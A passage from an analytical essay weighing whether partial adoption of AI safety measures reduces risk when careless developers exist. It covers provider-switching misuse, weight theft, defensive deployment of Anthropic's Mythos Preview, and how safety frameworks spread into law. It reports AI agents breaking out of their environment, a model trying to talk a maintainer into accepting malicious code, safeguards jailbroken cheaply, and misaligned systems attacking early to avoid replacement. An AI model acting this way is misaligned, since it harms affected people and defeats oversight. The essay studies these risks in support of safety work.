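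They also disagreed about whether buyers would reward a developer for having an aligned system. Scher compared this to the small premium customers pay for goods from ethical companies, and guessed that fewer than 500 people could check a technical proof of alignment. Davidson replied that customers benefit personally from an AI that does what they want, and that most of them could rely on a regulator's verdict. A later commenter in the thread took the period since OpenAI's o3 model as a modest sign that companies will deploy misaligned systems despite user complaints.

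### Attackers can choose the least protected model

Misuse works differently because the attacker can choose which model to use. Someone whose request for help with a cyberattack is refused by one company's model can try another company's. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* calls the models worth trying the "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. An attacker has little reason to use a model off the frontier, because a more capable and less safe one is available. Most of the models on the frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

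FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held against its attacks in July 2026, but that it broke those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Two months earlier, it had found that even low-skill attackers could get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, in 98 to 100% of attempts. A determined attacker refused by Anthropic's or OpenAI's model could therefore turn to several others.

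The subtitle of FAR.AI's post is "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". That would be true if every blocked attacker switched to an unprotected model and found it just as useful. Suppose instead, using invented numbers, that four providers each receive 25 of every 100 attempts to get dangerous help. Two adopt safeguards that always work, which blocks 50 attempts. If 60% of the blocked attackers switch to the other two providers, 30 get help there, in addition to the 50 who were already using those providers. That makes 80 successful attempts, a fall of 20% rather than 50%. The table gives the number of successful attempts in other cases.

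| Providers with safeguards | Nobody switches | 60% switch | Everybody switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 25 | 70 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If nobody switches providers, each provider's safeguards prevent the same number of attempts, but if everybody does, only the safeguards of the last provider to adopt them prevent any. With 60% switching, the first three providers to adopt safeguards prevent ten attempts each and the fourth prevents seventy. That is a strong reason to care about the last provider, but preventing the first thirty attempts could still matter a good deal. If each successful attempt had a one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, two careful providers would lower the risk from about 1% to about 0.8%.

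The most dangerous attackers are probably also the most persistent. A bored teenager may give up after a refusal, while a group that has spent years trying to make a biological weapon will try every model it can reach. So successful attempts could fall by 20% overall while the serious ones fall by much less. But if the careful providers have the best models, an attacker who switches to another provider gets less help than before. Safeguards therefore matter most at the most capable developers, at least until the others catch up.

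Partly effective safeguards at every provider can stop more attackers than perfect safeguards at half of them. Suppose all four providers adopt safeguards that stop half of attempts, and 60% of blocked attackers move on to the next provider each time until none are left. About 71 of the 100 attackers get help, compared with 80 when two providers have perfect safeguards and two have none. This assumes that each safeguard fails independently. If the same trick works on all four, an attacker who fails once gains nothing by switching, and only 50 get help. Shared weaknesses therefore let fewer attackers succeed in this example, although an attacker who discovers a trick that works everywhere can use it repeatedly.

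### Stolen models

Someone who steals a model's weights gets around all of its safeguards, and one theft may supply many attackers, because the thief can copy the weights and pass them on.

Scher uses made-up numbers to show why more projects could mean more thefts. If hackers have a 50% chance of stealing from a single national project, they might have only a 33% chance against each of three projects, because they have to divide their effort. But if the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%.

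His numbers also show that partial adoption could reduce the risk. If two of the three projects became impossible to rob and the hackers kept spending the same effort on the third, the chance of a theft would fall from 70% to 33%. The hackers would more likely turn all their effort on the third project, which on Scher's assumptions would bring the chance back up to 50%. That is still 20 percentage points lower than before. The reduction would be smaller if the hackers were good enough to be almost certain of robbing the third project.

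One commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. Hadshar answered that what matters is whether each project is secure enough given the danger, not how it compares with a single project. She expected that the US government could give two to five projects the kind of protection needed against capable foreign states. If she is right, this weakest-link problem can be solved with an ordinary minimum security standard for every project. Forethought also notes that a single national project might provoke earlier and more serious attempts at theft, so fewer targets wouldn't necessarily mean fewer thefts.

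How much the least secure developer matters depends on how capable its model is. If its model is two years behind the others, a thief gets two-year-old capabilities. If its model is as capable as theirs, a thief can get the same capabilities by stealing it, so the other developers' stronger security protects little except their own trade secrets.

### Accidents with a developer's own agents

The incidents of 2026 fit the premise badly. The July break-out by OpenAI's agents did little economic damage. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 made headlines for trying to talk the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. Neither company's failure made the other's precautions pointless. Each failure did its own harm, so if Anthropic had prevented its incident, there would have been one fewer incident regardless of what happened at OpenAI.

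Harm of this kind adds up across developers. Suppose five developers each cause two such accidents a year. If four of them adopt a measure that prevents all of theirs, the yearly total falls from ten to two, and the fifth developer's carelessness doesn't cancel any of that improvement. A measure that prevents half of the accidents at all five would also be worth having, since it would cut the total to five.

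The companies where these accidents happened had safety teams and published policies. A careful company can have an accident too, especially if it runs more agents or gives them harder tasks, so the danger doesn't come only from the careless fifth developer in the argument. Companies that look for incidents and disclose them will also seem more accident-prone than companies that don't. Making the leading developers' own agents safer therefore removes a danger that has already appeared, whatever the fifth developer does.

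The evidence from 2026 supports partial adoption for systems like that year's, but it can't show that one developer's accidents will stay small when its agents are much stronger. An agent that slips malicious code into widely used software could harm thousands of organisations at once. If people can't shut down an escaped system, the accident turns into a takeover attempt, and the harm is no longer limited to a few victims.

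### Obedient systems and hostile people

Disaster could follow even if every developer solved alignment, as alignment researcher Seth Herd argued in the forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He expects developers who succeed at alignment will mostly build systems that follow their owners' instructions. If nobody stops AGI from spreading, more and more people will command such systems, and some will be vicious.

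Herd then supposes that the systems can improve themselves, so an owner could hide one while it becomes much more intelligent and develops new weapons. Whoever attacks first would probably win. Better people might hold back in the hope of peace, and a hostile person could take advantage of their restraint. Herd doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, but he finds it frighteningly likely. The situation resembles Bostrom's case of powerful states that each gain by striking first, except that the group of possible attackers keeps growing.

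Herd's scenario is in one way more pessimistic than the argument about partial success, which leaves open the hope that a safety method would be enough if every developer adopted it. In Herd's scenario, every developer adopts a working alignment method, and a single hostile owner can still cause a catastrophe. Preventing that would require a different safety measure, such as limits on who can command powerful systems or models that refuse to carry out attacks for anyone. But refusal only helps if the owner can't train it away.

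As in the dispute between Scher and Davidson, the answer depends on whether defenders with equally good systems can detect and resist an attack. If they can, one hostile owner among many isn't enough to cause a disaster. But if the first attacker nearly always wins, it hardly matters how well everyone else behaves. Herd's argument also depends on hidden self-improvement being fast, since a slow build-up would give others time to notice.

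Davidson and Hadshar worry mainly about hostile people at the top of a leading project. If the project were far ahead of its rivals, a small group could use it to seize permanent control, perhaps with AI systems secretly loyal to them. A careless developer in fifth place couldn't do this, so safeguards matter most at the leading project. They suggest outside oversight, cheap access for everyone else to models nearly as good as the best, and a rule that the leader must sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

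These remedies conflict with Scher's and Herd's. Selling weights makes it harder for the leader to dominate, but it also gives more people systems they could misuse or lose control of. A single project reduces the number of developers who could cause a catastrophe, but it leaves nobody outside it strong enough to resist its owners. Which danger seems worse depends partly on how likely AI takeover is. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, a lower estimate than many people in the field give. One commenter replied that concentrated power in human hands is only a worry if humans keep control of the AI, and that rule by almost any human group would be better than losing control.

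The table sets out how the value of partial adoption varies from one danger to another.

| Danger | Type of good | Value of partial adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one misaligned system that nobody can resist | Summation if failures are independent, weakest-link if they are nested | Often large if failures are independent and each developer's risk is moderate; close to nothing if they are nested |
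| Takeover attempt that aligned systems can resist | Close to best-shot | High, since one capable adopter may protect everybody |
| Misuse of publicly available models | Between summation and weakest-link | Depends on how many attackers switch; higher if the adopters have the best models |
| Theft of model weights | Close to weakest-link among equally capable models | Small against the best thieves, larger against others |
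| Accidents with a developer's own agents | Summation, while the harm stays limited | In proportion to the accidents prevented |
| Hostile people commanding obedient systems | Weakest-link among owners if the first attacker wins | None from alignment alone, even if every developer adopts it; some from limits on access |
| Seizure of power through the leading project | Depends on the leader | High if the leader adopts, low if only the others do |

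## What careful developers can do before others catch up

The argument assumes that a careless developer will reach dangerous capability soon after the leaders, and that the leaders can't do anything useful before then. Several groups have measured that lag, at least for 2026 systems. It is harder to judge what careful developers could get done in that time, although two of them made a real attempt that year.

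### How long the lead is

Most of the measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Open-weight models are a fair stand-in for the careless fifth developer's models, since users can remove their safeguards and the developer can't take them back. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months. That gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025, so open models don't seem to have been catching up overall.

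Open-weight models may have been catching up in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them and a model may stall for lack of planning ability rather than hacking skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, using Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

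The true gap may be nearly eight months instead of four. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public tests with private ones, concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the private tests may overstate it, because outside hosting companies sometimes run a worse version of an open model than its developer intended.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much more capable the leading models are by the time a rival reaches a given level. yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60 by then. So when attackers get a model that can do some new kind of damage, defenders may already have a better one.

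In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky supposed that the next laboratory would catch up in six months. The figure was only an illustration, but it is close to the lead people measured four years later. The lead can be even shorter among closed developers. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. If one of the leading companies turned out to be careless, the others might have only weeks before it caught up.

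The timing premise looks about right for the systems of 2026. It could fail later if AI begins to do most AI research, because the developer with the best research system might pull away. Even a steady four-month lead could matter. In Gan's model, most of the danger falls in the last three months of takeoff, so a rival four months behind would enter that period one month after the leader had finished it. During that month, the leader would have a far more capable system than anyone else.

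### What a delay is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that careless systems bring a 10% risk of catastrophe each year once they exist. The danger ends five years from now, when somebody finds a way of aligning AI that is cheap enough for everyone to use. If the careless systems exist from the start, the world has to survive five dangerous years, and the total risk is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If they arrive a year later, only four dangerous years are left and the risk is 34%. A delay of four months, the average lag that Epoch AI found, would lower the risk from 41% to about 39%.

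If the danger never ends, a delay hardly changes the result. The table compares a one-year delay with a measure that halves the yearly risk.

| | Danger ends in year five | Danger never ends: risk over 20 years | Danger never ends: risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless systems exist from the start | 41% | 87.8% | 99.5% |
| They arrive a year later | 34% | 86.5% | 99.4% |
| They exist from the start, but defences halve the yearly risk | 23% | 64.2% | 92.3% |

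Yudkowsky is right that restraint only postpones the deadline, in the sense that it gives everyone alive an extra year, which is worth having, but leaves the long-run odds the same. Even halving the risk doesn't prevent an eventual catastrophe if the danger never ends.

The 34% also holds only if delaying the careless systems doesn't delay the solution too. If researchers can learn how to align dangerous systems only by studying the careless ones, the end of the danger also moves back by a year, and the world still faces five dangerous years. If they can make progress beforehand with the leaders' own models, the delay can shorten the dangerous period by the full year. A lead therefore helps only if people use it to finish something, either a method that ends the danger sooner or a defence that makes each dangerous year less dangerous.

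### Christiano's alternative to a pivotal act

Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act is the only thing worth finishing. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied to him in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano agrees that AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, that this might look like a sudden coup, and that a policy of not building powerful AI would be very hard to maintain. But he calls the notion of a pivotal act misguided, because he thinks aligned systems can greatly reduce the risk from unaligned ones through many contributions, none of which has to be decisive.

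One contribution is alignment research, which would end the danger sooner. Christiano expects AI to become useful for this well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research in general, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expects the danger to come first. A critic of Christiano's list suggests that researchers may find it much easier to write down a measurable goal for making AI more capable than for making it aligned, in which case AI would speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

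Aligned systems could also help demonstrate the danger convincingly, which might lead governments or rivals to act. And they could use up what Christiano calls the "free energy" that an unaligned system might use to grow explosively. He doesn't give examples, but poorly secured computers and easy ways of making money would presumably count. Aligned systems could fix the security holes and take the profitable work before a misaligned system arrives.

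He also objects to pivotal acts on political grounds. A laboratory with enough power to stop everyone else from building AI could also dictate a new world order, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political influence is more likely to succeed. It would have to be unusually successful by historical standards, but he puts the chance of that well above Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's overall odds of survival.

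Much of this disagreement depends on how suddenly AI improves. If progress is gradual, slightly weaker AI systems will already exist when a misaligned system able to overpower humanity appears, and many of them could be helping with defence. If one project jumps far ahead in a few weeks, there may be no such helpers, and the outcome depends entirely on the first system to become that powerful. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is much too confident that AI will improve in sharp jumps. But Christiano admits that he states most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so his list shows that the pessimistic premise is contestable but doesn't refute it.

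### Racing through a minefield

Later in 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described what careful developers could do in more detail. He compared the situation to a race through a minefield, where each player hopes to get ahead but anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine big enough to endanger all the racers. Karnofsky therefore accepts that one careless developer could endanger everyone. He hopes that at any given time the cautious developers and governments will together be strong enough to "contain" the incautious ones, either by keeping them from deploying a misaligned system or by keeping such a system from causing a catastrophe once it is running.

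Alignment is the first of Karnofsky's measures. By itself it protects the world only from the careful developer's own system, but a developer that can't trust its AI can't safely use it to defend anyone. Karnofsky warns that making a system safe enough to sell may take much less work than making it safe enough to trust. Training can remove the bad behaviour that people notice while teaching the system to hide the rest. He suggests building systems without far-reaching aims, having some AIs check others, and examining a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour for signs of danger.

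He also wants careful developers to assess the threat and show it to others. They might, for example, train a small system to behave dangerously so that people can study it. If the danger is high, the evidence could persuade many others to slow down. If it is low, careful developers can move faster, so that they, rather than less careful developers, have the leading systems.

Two of the measures affect how long the lead lasts. The first is deals or even mergers between companies, which could reduce the pressure to hurry but need a willing partner. The second is control of information, where a developer can do more on its own. Karnofsky would share safety techniques widely, share demonstrations of what new systems can do only with some people, and share model weights with nobody. He includes strong security in this measure, since a theft of the weights can end a lead overnight. He concedes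 that the categories overlap, because learning how to make a system safe may also help people build one.

Global monitoring is the measure most directly aimed at a developer that refuses to cooperate. Karnofsky imagines it growing in stages. Researchers would develop tests for dangerous systems, and the leading companies would promise not to deploy a system that fails them. Employees and investors would then press newer companies to promise the same. Eventually governments would turn the promises into laws and treaties, and watch for projects that use large amounts of computing power without explaining their safety practices. He compares this with US monitoring for secret nuclear weapons programmes, and lists sanctions, cyberattacks and military force as possible responses. A complete version would remove the threat, but he thinks a partial one could still delay it.

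The last measure is defensive deployment, which means putting powerful AI to work quickly once there is good reason to think it safe. Such systems could help with all the other measures. With them in use, a misaligned system of similar strength would find fewer security holes and would have to compete for money and allies.

In a longer version of the argument, Karnofsky imagines a company called Magma that has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy comparable AI. The lags measured in 2026 are around the bottom of that range or below it. Magma can use its safe systems to build better ones and try to stay ahead, so it doesn't have to finish everything within that time. But this works only if the careful side keeps its advantage at every step, and Karnofsky doesn't claim it will. He would find the situation nerve-racking even if safe AI took only about 10% more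 effort than unsafe AI, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

### Defence and central control

A pessimist such as Scher would reply that most of this will fail because attack is easier than defence, and that the part that might work is a form of central control. Patching software and publishing warnings don't stop a reckless developer. A worldwide monitoring system that can shut the developer down would work, but the protection would come from whoever runs that system, and the careful developers' own safe models would hardly matter. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint when he wrote that using AI to improve public debate would be "cool" but wouldn't stop the other laboratory.

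Karnofsky grants part of this. If ordinary measures look likely to fail, he thinks governments may have to suppress dangerous projects by whatever means they can. But careful developers would still strongly affect whether such control came about and whether it worked. Governments are unlikely to threaten another country over AI unless someone has shown them convincing evidence of danger, and they might need trustworthy AI to do the monitoring. Partial defences can also reduce risk without anyone controlling the world. In the example above, defences that stop half of the danger each year lower the five-year risk from 41% to 23%.

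The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that misaligned systems may attack too early, which is another reason for some hope. A system that expects its developer to replace it within months might try to take over despite poor odds, because waiting would leave it no chance at all. It might also overestimate itself. Defenders would then face weak attackers first and could learn from beating them. But the same reasoning implies more attempts, and people may not learn much from the early ones.

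Computer security is the one field where both attackers and defenders already use strong AI, and people there disagree about which side benefits. Hugging Face, one of the companies attacked in the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the article called this overstated because ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, and hospitals can't adapt that fast.

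### Giving defenders the strongest model first

Anthropic tried something close to Karnofsky's defensive deployment in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic kept the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to organisations that maintain important software so they could fix the flaws before attackers had an equally good model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners and puts Anthropic's support at up to $100 million in free use of the model. OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. In the blog post *A year to fix security*, jyn is otherwise alarmed about open-weight models but credits both programmes with "a lot of good", though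 the detailed counts come from Glasswing.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first weeks about 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Human experts, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were in fact serious.

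The number of flaws fixed depended heavily on who had to fix them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 in one version while it was testing the model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* gives Mozilla's total for April as 423 security fixes, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla declared in *The zero-days are numbered* that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." But the increase was only partly due to the withheld model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes it both to better models and to much better techniques for using them. And in three weeks Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale.

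Open-source projects did far worse. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and their maintainers had fixed 75. Anthropic pointed out that most of the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws remained and that its count probably missed some fixes. But it said the people who check and repair the code were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

Six months later the backlog had grown. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reviews Anthropic's public records. By 2 November, Anthropic listed 37,966 findings in open-source software and marked 217 of them, or 0.6%, as fixed. In the previous two months it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six,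 all minor.

The 0.6% figure makes the programme look worse than it was. Anthropic had not yet made most of the 37,966 findings public, so the maintainers had little chance to fix them. The records also leave out the code that Apple, Mozilla and the other partners fixed themselves. Even so, 15 fixes in two months is hard to explain by poor record-keeping alone. The security expert Bruce Schneier was already suspicious in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

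VulnCheck also counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had discovered, and found that attackers had used only two. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But we would also expect few attacks if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, so the figure doesn't settle whether the danger was exaggerated.

An attacker needs only one flaw, so fixing some of them helps less than one might hope. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding and using each one, which gives an 88% chance of getting in. Fixing ten flaws lowers that chance to 65%, a drop of 23 percentage points, and fixing eight more lowers it to 19%, a drop of 46. Mozilla's concentrated effort on one browser may therefore have done more for its users than the same number of fixes spread over hundreds of projects, although those fixes would still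 have helped somewhat.

Meanwhile, rivals were catching up about as fast as measurements of the lead would suggest. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model helped with attacks without any resistance.

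Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models, but trailed both at building attacks. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag of six to seven months, which would put GLM-5.3 at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model two weeks before releasing the weights, so even an open-weight developer gave defenders a short head start.

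When attackers catch up, they may also pay much less. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that performed about as well. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents.

A published fix can help attackers because it shows where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model turned eight of them into working attacks on browsers that hadn't been updated. Epoch AI reports that by late October an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had built working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, for roughly $1,000 each. A fix protects people only once they install it, and until then publishing it may put them in more danger.

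Four to seven months was thus long enough for a well-staffed company to fix much of its own software, but far too short for volunteers to work through tens of thousands of flaws. The limit in 2026 was the number of people available to check and install fixes. A careful developer can help by paying for more people or by building AI that does the checking. At the start, Anthropic pledged $4 million to open-source security groups, much less than the $100 million in free use of the model that finds the flaws.

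Software is also one of the easier things to defend. Mozilla can send an update to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine has to go through trials and then reach people one at a time. If the first dangerous use of a careless developer's model were an engineered virus, the same lead would probably give much less protection.

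## How safety measures spread from one developer to another

A careful developer that can't stop a careless rival might still get it to be more careful. The argument that partial success is worth nothing depends on its last premise, that developers who adopt a safety measure don't lead the others to copy it or slow down. Whether others copy a measure is easier to test than whether they slow down, because one safety measure has now had three years to spread.

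### From one company's policy to law

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was built on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would add stricter protections against misuse and theft. GovAI notes that no company had published such a policy before. Anthropic wanted others to copy it, and the forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes the company's hope for a "race to the top", in which competition would push laboratories to solve safety problems.

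OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it counted this as a success and wrote that both companies had acted within a few months, though Google DeepMind took eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries promised to publish documents of this kind, now called frontier safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025.

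Some developers took a long time to publish a safety framework. Meta's came 17 months after Anthropic's. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had no public safety policy, though they had said they would write one. Meta and xAI have since done so, but DeepSeek is not among the 12 developers whose frameworks Bengio and colleagues compare. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made separate voluntary pledges through an industry alliance.

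Lawmakers then took up the idea. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, and in 2025 the EU published a code of practice to help them comply. For the most advanced models, the code covers risk assessment, safeguards, security and the reporting of serious incidents. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral.

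Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Bengio and colleagues compare 12 developers and list six of them as signatories. The other six didn't all refuse, since some may have little business in Europe. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in another way.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. Anthropic cites it, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code as examples of governments starting to require what its own policy was meant to encourage. Within about two years, a practice that began at one company had become a legal duty for some of its rivals, so the premise is false if it means that safety practices never spread.

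### What the copies contain

The frameworks differ most in what a company must do when it finds that a model is dangerous. At OpenAI's highest level of risk, the company must halt development until its safeguards are strong enough. Microsoft's framework calls for further review and safeguards. Nvidia's highest level requires a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as Nvidia's own AI ethics committee. A company could therefore publish a framework without promising to stop work on a dangerous model.

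Later safety frameworks were not always weaker than earlier ones. Meta was one of the last large American companies to publish one, and its framework is among the strictest on paper. It forbids release at the second-highest level of risk and requires Meta to stop development at the highest, but it covers fewer dangers than most. In February 2026, Anthropic, which started the practice of publishing frameworks, dropped its own promise to pause.

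It is uncertain how much any of these documents reduces risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that the frameworks typically set no numerical limits on risk, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, and that there is no standard system of outside audits. They also cite a study that found AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

A developer can also have a framework without a working safeguard behind it. Google and xAI both had frameworks when FAR.AI cheaply broke their models' protections in July 2026. A rival can copy a policy document in a few weeks, but building the protections takes the cooperation of a dozen busy teams. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, describes this work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic had to build its classifiers into the systems that serve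 customers and keep them cheap to run. It also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners selling the model applied the same rules. He believes that Anthropic would not have managed this without something like its policy.

Some safeguards have spread from one developer to another. Anthropic reports that several companies have adopted classifiers like its own to guard against biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra protections in 2025, after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

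Laws have mostly required the easier safety measures. Karnofsky says that much of the most promising regulation requires developers to have a framework, but that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a measure would slow the industry, so they find it much easier to require what developers already do. Such a law changes little for the leading developers, but it could change a good deal for a careless fifth developer if it applies to them. It may not apply to a company that releases its model weights from another country.

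### Who deserves the credit

Anthropic may have had less influence than this history suggests. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, objects that similar frameworks at rival companies don't prove Anthropic's influence, because pressure from regulators could also have produced them. The dates are consistent with this, as Google DeepMind published its framework in the same month as the Seoul summit. Karnofsky's account suggests another shared cause, since he and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed and pitched the idea of such policies in 2023. Other companies might therefore have adopted it without Anthropic.

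Even a hostile review of the 2026 revision, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own frameworks. Nobody can test this directly, because we can't observe what would have happened in 2023 without Anthropic. If outside pressure led the other developers to adopt their frameworks, those frameworks don't count as a benefit of Anthropic's adoption, although a working example at one company probably made the regulators' job easier.

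A developer's influence can also make its rivals less careful. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If developers are as ready to copy each other in dropping safety measures as in adopting them, a developer that adopts a measure early and later drops it may leave the others no safer than before.

Copying may also be too slow, because the leading developers are not far ahead of their rivals. Suppose a leading developer invents a safeguard on the day its model becomes dangerous, and the safeguard takes as long to spread as Meta took to publish a framework. Rivals a few months behind would then have dangerous models for about a year before adopting it. It works much better to start spreading a measure before anyone needs it. If-then commitments help because a company can agree today to protections for a model it hasn't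 built.

### Making safety cheap enough to copy

Anthropic's policy page, in the version of May 2026, gives "exportable" as one of three qualities that risk governance should have. Anthropic (2026) does not promise there that anyone will import it. Karnofsky thinks that depends mostly on the price. In July 2025, in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, he argued that a company at the frontier can develop measures that reduce risk, make them cheap and practical, and so make it more likely that its competitors will use them. (He is married to Anthropic's president and says himself that he isn't a neutral party.)

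Karnofsky's model for spreading safety measures is a campaign for farm animals. His former organisation, Open Philanthropy, paid advocates to ask grocers and fast-food chains to promise to buy only eggs from cage-free hens. The companies disliked the bad publicity from even ten protesters, and the change was cheap, so many of them agreed. Once a few had done so, the rest followed quickly. Karnofsky puts adherence to the pledges at about 50%, maybe more, and calls the campaign the most successful programme Open Philanthropy has had. A law would have done more for the hens but been far harder to win.

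The comparison with animal welfare has a weakness, which Karnofsky partly acknowledges when he says that the model for AI should be similar but not identical. Animal welfare is a summation good, so if half the companies keep their promise, about half the hens are better off. For dangers that work more like a weakest link, 50% adherence might achieve very little. Karnofsky also says he sees no way to get the risk from AI down to a low level without government. He wants companies to take the measures that require little money or effort because they would help, but he doesn't claim they would be enough.

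Developers can also share their methods directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how they can exchange alignment techniques, tell each other about accidents and near misses, test each other's models, or share computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. That year, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share safety information, though few details of the arrangement are public.

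Fear of antitrust law may hold back the spread of safety measures between developers. Competitors can break US antitrust law by agreeing to limit what they sell or by exchanging sensitive commercial information. Felstead argues that even an unfounded worry about breaking the law can deter companies from working together on safety, and he proposes that the government spell out what it allows. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024.

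A legal safe harbour would be most useful to companies that already want to cooperate. The careless fifth developer may not belong to the forum, and Felstead's paper doesn't list xAI as a member. Published research matters more than private agreements for a company outside the forum, because the company can use a published method without joining anything or admitting that it has a problem.

### What customers notice

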